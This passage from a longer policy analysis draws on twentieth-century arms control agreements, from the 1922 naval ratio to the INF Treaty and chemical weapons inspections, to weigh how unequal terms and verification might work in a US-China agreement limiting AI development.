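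Congress can still intervene in a political commitment when carrying it out requires the president to relax restrictions that Congress has put into law. In 2015 Congress gave itself time to review the Iran nuclear agreement before President Obama could lift sanctions it had imposed on Iran. The Senate passed that review law 98 to 1. In September, 58 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution against the agreement, two short of the 60 they needed, so the agreement survived. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress a similar chance to intervene in an AI deal that included chip sales, but not in one made up only of warnings, talks and shared principles.

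Trump or a successor could also abandon an AI agreement without a vote, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. Trump's term ends in January 2029, two years after the new Congress meets, so Chinese officials would have to decide how much to give up for a promise that might end when he leaves office.

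## Unequal terms and inspections in earlier arms agreements

An AI agreement would almost certainly burden one country more than the other, and the agreement's opponents in that country would complain about it. Japanese, American and Soviet leaders faced that complaint in the twentieth century after accepting unequal limits on ships or missiles. China has mostly avoided such limits, but it has let foreign inspectors into its factories hundreds of times.

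### Japan and the naval ratio of 1922

By 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships faster than they could comfortably pay for them. When the Washington Naval Conference opened that November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, offered to scrap 30 large warships, some half-built, if Japan scrapped 17 and Britain made similar cuts. Five governments signed the resulting treaty on 6 February 1922 "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament" (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3.

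Japan had asked for 70 percent of American strength and got 60. The difference mattered because Japanese planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50 percent larger than the defending one. With ten ships against Japan's seven, the Americans would be only 43 percent stronger, but against six they would be 67 percent stronger. The US Navy made much the same calculation, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, so the American delegates insisted on 60. They could hold out because American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that the Japanese delegation had permission to give way.

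Kato Tomosaburo, who led that delegation, was an admiral and the navy minister, and he overruled the naval officers who protested. He argued that Japan needed good relations with the United States and couldn't afford an arms race. He also obtained Article XIX, which stopped the United States from adding fortifications in the Philippines and Guam. Without strong bases there, the American fleet would have had to fight thousands of miles from its nearest large dockyard. This restriction probably helped Japan more than another 50,000 tons of battleships would have. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that Kato saw an advantage in limiting the American fleet. The United States could build far faster than Japan, so without a treaty Japan might have ended up with much less than 60 percent.

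The US Senate approved the treaty 74 to 1. Japanese resentment was strongest in the navy, and it grew after Kato died in 1923. Another admiral, Kato Hiroharu (no relation), had opposed the ratio at Washington, and by 1930 he was chief of the naval staff. That year Japan accepted a 10:10:6 ratio for heavy cruisers at a second conference, in London, although it was allowed tonnage equal to about 70 percent of the American total in smaller warships overall. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Kato Hiroharu tried to appeal to the emperor to block the treaty, and the navy claimed that the government had infringed the emperor's right to command the armed forces. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, got the treaty ratified anyway. An ultranationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year.

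Over the next few years, the treaties' opponents forced many officers who supported the treaties out of senior naval posts. In 1934 Japan proposed replacing the ratio with a "common upper limit" for every country, much like the ceilings now proposed for AI. The Americans and the British refused because they had more than one ocean to defend. Japan renounced the Washington treaty on 29 December 1934, and the treaty's limits expired two years later.

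The 5:5:3 ratio lasted 14 years and was only one of Japan's reasons for leaving. EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties* describes the decision as part of a wider turn to militarism that included the occupation of Manchuria in 1931. But the ratio gave the militarists a grievance that anyone could understand, while explaining the value of Article XIX required a map and some knowledge of naval logistics. The treaty's end didn't help Japan much. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the US Navy by about 70 percent, an expansion Japan had no hope of matching.

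### SALT I and the demand for equal numbers

Fifty years after the naval treaty, the United States accepted the lower limits in an agreement with the Soviet Union. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in May 1972 with a treaty on missile defences and a five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles. The interim agreement froze the number of launchers (land-based silos and submarine tubes) but did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on each missile. The launcher figures below come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, and the others are approximate.

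| In 1972 | United States | Soviet Union | Limited by the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 | Yes |
| Missile tubes on submarines | 656 | 740 | Yes |
| Long-range bombers | 450 | 140 | No |
| Warheads and bombs on long-range forces | 5,700 | 2,500 | No |

The United States could increase its submarine missile tubes to 710 and the Soviet Union to 950, but only by retiring older launchers. Their total launchers therefore stayed at 1,710 and 2,358, which allowed the Soviet Union 38 percent more.

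*Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972) sets out the administration's defence of these numbers. The United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union had been adding them quickly, so a freeze would stop only the Soviet programme. The Americans were also fitting several warheads to each missile (MIRV), which would raise the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to 2,100. The notes concede that the Soviets might not have intended to build more launchers anyway. *The Aftermath of SALT* points out that the United States also had carrier aircraft that could reach Soviet territory, which the agreement didn't count.

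Much of the domestic dispute was about what to compare the agreement with. Its defenders compared the agreed numbers with what the Soviet Union might have built by 1977 without a deal and ignored the levels at the start of the talks, according to an analysis from the archive of NIPP (2022). That comparison showed a gain for the United States. Compared with the starting levels, however, the United States had let the Soviet Union overtake it and then formally acknowledged this in the agreement. The same argument would arise in Beijing over a speed limit that put China's inferiority in writing.

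Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state, led the critics. He proposed an amendment asking the president to reject any future treaty that set lower limits on intercontinental forces for the United States than for the Soviet Union, but he didn't try to defeat the interim agreement itself. *The Aftermath of SALT* reports that the administration supported him, and the Senate adopted the amendment 56 to 35 before approving the agreement 88 to 2. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that he could back the agreement only if Congress funded new submarines and bombers.

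The American advantage in MIRVs, which had made the unequal missile limits tolerable, didn't last. The Soviet Union tested multiple warheads in 1973 and began deploying them in 1975, on missiles large enough to carry more warheads than American missiles could. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the agreement, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs.

American negotiators followed Jackson's rule in SALT II, signed in 1979. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* gives the treaty's equal ceilings as 2,400 missiles and bombers for each country, of which 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads. Critics complained that the Soviet Union could keep 308 very heavy missiles while the United States had none. The treaty was already in trouble in the Senate when the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended its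 chances of approval. Presidents Carter and Reagan still kept to its terms for years, as long as the Soviet Union did too. The unequal agreement had passed almost unanimously, while the equal one never came to a vote, so equal numbers alone are clearly not enough to win approval. Trust in the other government and the state of relations when the Senate considered each agreement seem to have mattered at least as much.

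### Why Moscow destroyed twice as many missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. To comply, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846 (Lifflander 2012).

The Soviet missiles could hit Western Europe and much of Asia but not the American mainland. The American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Moscow gave up a thousand more missiles than Washington did, but in return it removed a direct threat to its own territory, while the United States removed a threat mainly to its allies.

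Moscow had found the same terms unacceptable in 1981, when Reagan offered to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s. Soviet leaders feared the American missiles but were reluctant to give up their own, according to *Milestones*, the State Department's diplomatic history. When the Americans deployed their missiles in late 1983, Soviet negotiators walked out. They returned in 1985, the year Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Brookings (2016) describes him questioning why the country spent so much on its military when its economy was in such trouble.

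Gorbachev then made most of the concessions. He had insisted on settling medium-range missiles, long-range missiles and missile defences together, but in February 1987 he agreed to deal with the medium-range missiles alone. He later agreed to include the new SS-23, although Soviet generals said it fell outside the treaty because it could fly only 400 km. The National Security Archive (2019), which published the declassified records, concludes that he was trying to prepare for a treaty halving long-range weapons. The generals were angry about the SS-23 but in no position to resist. In May 1987 a West German teenager had landed a small plane next to Red Square, and Gorbachev had used the embarrassment to dismiss his defence minister and many senior officers.

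The unequal numbers favoured the United States, and the Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5. Both countries finished destroying the missiles by June 1991. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, could build as many such missiles as it liked.

The INF Treaty is the best historical support for McGuire's advice to put pressure on China first and negotiate later, since Moscow accepted the American terms only after US missiles had arrived in Europe. But by then the Soviet Union also had a leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons, and Xi shows no sign of wanting to spend less on AI. Chinese strategists who blame the Soviet decline partly on such concessions would see the treaty as a warning.

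The inspections went further than either country had allowed before. The treaty came with a 126-page appendix listing the location of each missile site, with drawings and map coordinates. American inspectors lived for 13 years beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet and then Russian inspectors lived beside a privately owned rocket plant in Magna, Utah, so there is a precedent for stationing foreign inspectors at an American company. But the United States accepted less inspection than it had first proposed. It had suggested inspections at almost any site, apparently without expecting Moscow to agree. When Gorbachev did, American intelligence agencies and defence companies realised that Soviet inspectors could demand to see their buildings too, and Washington narrowed its proposal to a list of declared sites.

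### China's refusal to negotiate from behind

China is on the favoured side of a very unequal arms treaty, the 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises only countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, and China had tested one in 1964. Every other member must give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections of its nuclear industry, while the five recognised states need only negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Beijing at first denounced the treaty as an American and Soviet attempt to keep a monopoly. It joined in 1992, by which time the treaty also protected China's own privileged position.

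China has been much less willing to join talks in which it would be the weaker party. In 2019 the Trump administration said it wanted to bring China into New START, which then capped American and Russian deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each. China's foreign ministry ruled out any negotiation on a three-way nuclear disarmament agreement (Wu, 2019). In June 2020 ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying said that China's forces were "not on the same order of magnitude" as American and Russian forces and that it was not yet the right time to join talks (China Daily, 2020). When American and Russian negotiators met in Vienna later that month, the American envoy photographed empty seats with Chinese flags in front of them. In August 2025 the ministry called the idea of three-way talks "neither reasonable nor realistic" (Blackburn, 2025).

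Beijing set out its reasons most fully in a 2025 white paper from the State Council Information Office, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The paper says the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should first make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. It says the other nuclear-weapon states should join "when conditions are ripe", but doesn't define those conditions. It also argues that transparency should be voluntary and that transparency about intentions matters most at present. It presents China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the most practical kind of transparency.

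UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair* cites estimates for January 2026 of about 620 Chinese warheads, 5,042 American and 5,420 Russian. A freeze would leave the United States with about eight times as many as China. But unfairness doesn't fully explain China's refusal to join talks. China had roughly 290 warheads in 2019, so if it had joined New START on equal terms, it could have increased its deployed force fivefold without breaking the limit. Nobody formally offered China those terms, but it chose not to find out whether they were available. China probably also wanted to keep its missiles hidden. A country with few missiles is safer if an attacker can't be sure of finding them all, and New START required each side to declare and display its missiles.

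China's position may have softened slightly in November 2026. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen, they agreed to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks", according to Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration sets no limits. Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the other two countries make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). This is weak evidence of a new policy, because China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, had repeated the demand at the UN a month earlier, according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026).

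Trump gave a rare hint of what China might want when he told Fox News that the Chinese had asked whether he would cut 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing" to do. Even after such a cut, the United States would have about five times as many warheads as China.

Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a crisis line among the three countries. China therefore takes much the same position on nuclear weapons as on AI, favoring talks and crisis communication but not limits. It may become more willing to discuss limits as it catches up with the United States and Russia. SIPRI, a Swedish institute quoted by DW, estimates that China could have as many intercontinental missiles as either country by about 2030.

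Chinese officials could easily adapt their nuclear argument to AI by saying that the country with the most chips should slow down first. It would be harder for them to argue that China is too small to take part, because its best models are only months behind American ones.

### The search of the *Yinhe*

China's worst experience of an inspection happened outside any treaty. In late July 1993, American intelligence agencies reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. An American diplomat recalled in an oral history that officials thought the intelligence was "solid gold" (van Heijst, ed., 2018). The intelligence went to the White House, where Anthony Lake, the national security adviser, insisted on acting.

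China denied the accusation. American warships and planes followed the ship around the Persian Gulf while American diplomats looked for a port that would let it dock for a search. Saudi officials eventually led an inspection of all 600 containers at Dammam, with Chinese officials present and American experts assisting. The inspectors were looking for two chemicals, thiodiglycol and thionyl chloride. The State Department admitted in early September that they had found neither, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Chemicals on Chinese Vessel, State Dept. Says*.

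Beijing demanded a public apology and compensation and called the United States a "self-styled world cop", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. Washington refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on intelligence from several sources.

The intelligence may have had some basis in fact. According to the Stanford University News Service, Hua Di, a Chinese missile expert then at Stanford, said in 1994 that his sources had told him somebody had intended to export the chemicals without the government's sponsorship or agreement. If so, Chinese leaders could have been sincere in their denials even if American analysts had a real basis for suspicion. An AI inspector might face the same difficulty when a company breaks a rule without its government's knowledge.

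That version has had little influence in China, where people still cite the *Yinhe* as a national humiliation, often alongside the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Chinese accounts commonly add that the Americans cut off the ship's GPS signal and left it adrift, and that this persuaded China to build its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou. The evidence for the GPS story is poor, but people who grew up with it would find it natural to suspect that Nvidia could switch off a chip. China's remedy was to build its own chips, as it had built its own navigation system.

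The search had no rules to protect the accused. The United States chose the target, supplied the evidence in secret and paid no compensation when the accusation turned out to be wrong. The ship lost about a month. China's navy could not have stopped an American ship in the same way. An AI treaty that allowed searches based on secret intelligence would remind Chinese officials of this search, and they would want penalties for false accusations.

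### Chemical weapons inspectors in both countries

China had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention a few months before the *Yinhe* affair, and both China and the United States ratified it in April 1997. The Congressional Research Service (2001) described the convention's inspections as the most extensive and intrusive in any arms control treaty, because they cover civilian factories as well as government sites. Members must declare plants that handle certain chemicals, including the two the Americans had looked for on the *Yinhe*, and inspectors from an international organisation in The Hague visit these plants. Any member can also request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects.

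China has become the most inspected member. According to the 2025 white paper, it had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian plants. The inspectors didn't work for the US government, and they visited sites that China had declared, under rules that apply to every member. The figures show that Chinese officials can accept foreigners examining commercial factories, and even boast about it, but not that China would admit anybody to an undeclared site.

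The United States was keen to inspect other countries but more hesitant to be inspected itself. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention 74 to 26, only seven votes more than it needed, and forbade inspectors to take chemical samples out of the country. A 1998 law then let the president "deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" if the inspection might threaten national security (GovInfo). These provisions were meant to protect military and commercial secrets, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Supporters of the convention objected that blocking a challenge inspection would violate its basic premise and that other countries would copy the exception. By 2025 no member had requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows whether a president would refuse one.

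Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* points out that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspections, and that the objections came from Congress. The industry had helped write the confidentiality rules, which let a factory cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. American companies also estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out, because members must restrict trade in some chemicals with countries outside the convention.

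If Congress insisted on a right to refuse inspections of chemical plants, it would surely want the same right for the data centres of OpenAI or the Pentagon. China would then want that right too, and each government could keep inspectors out of the sites that the other most wanted to see.

### What made unequal terms easier to defend

The INF Treaty took both countries from unequal numbers of missiles to zero. The naval treaty held Japan to a lower limit than the United States and Britain for as long as it lasted. A government can more easily defend a large one-time sacrifice that ends in equality than a smaller but permanent inferiority. A speed limit on AI development that kept the United States four times ahead would look to a Chinese critic much like the naval treaty's 5:5:3 ratio, while a ceiling that both countries eventually reached would look more like SALT II's equal limits.

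Compensation helped when the disadvantaged government valued it and could count on keeping it. Gorbachev got the Pershing missiles removed permanently under the INF Treaty, and Article XIX of the Washington Naval Treaty protected Japan for as long as the treaty lasted. The American lead in MIRVs at the time of SALT I was very valuable in 1972 but much less so by 1977. Chip sales could similarly lose their value to Beijing if Nvidia released a better chip the next year.

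Who defended the terms at home also mattered. Kato Tomosaburo could win support for the naval ratio because he was an admiral, and Gorbachev could impose the INF Treaty because he had just humbled his generals. But Kato died within two years, and the officers he had silenced were still in the navy. Xi's control over the Chinese military might let him accept terms that a weaker leader couldn't, but it wouldn't ensure that his successors honoured them.

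### Where AI differs from ships and missiles

The 1922 naval treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took about three years to build, in a dockyard that foreign naval attachés could often see. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could confirm that a missile was gone by watching workers crush or burn it. Governments could count AI chips in much the same way, but a copy of a deleted model may survive on a pocket-sized drive.

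Evidence of AI training also disappears faster than evidence of chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can make inspectors wait up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country before letting them into a suspected site. Traces of a nerve agent can survive in pipes and soil for much longer than that, but a technician could erase the records of an AI training run in an afternoon. Even the 24-hour wait in MIRI's draft treaty would probably be too long unless tamper-proof equipment had already recorded what the chips were doing.

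Each government would also learn less from counting chips than governments once learned from counting ships. MIRVs made the launcher totals in SALT I misleading by putting several warheads on one missile. More efficient training methods would make chip counts misleading in a similar way, because the same chips could train more capable models.

Limits on weapons usually saved money. Battleships and SS-20s earned nothing, and both Kato and Gorbachev could tell their colleagues that the country would be richer without them, but frontier models are what AI companies sell. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for inspecting a profitable industry, but it bans nerve gas, which chemical companies didn't sell, and lets them keep making plastics and pesticides. An agreement against AI-designed pathogens would resemble it more closely than a limit on frontier training would.

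Slow negotiations would also be a problem. SALT I took two and a half years and INF took six, including the Soviet walkout. The American lead in AI is much shorter than either, so talks of that length might begin with one country ahead and end with the other ahead, and the delegates would have to keep recalculating which terms favoured them. The Washington conference took less than three months, partly because Hughes proposed that everyone stop building immediately and based the limits on existing fleets. That formula would also be quick to negotiate for AI, but it would preserve the American lead and give Chinese opponents the same grievance that the Japanese navy had.
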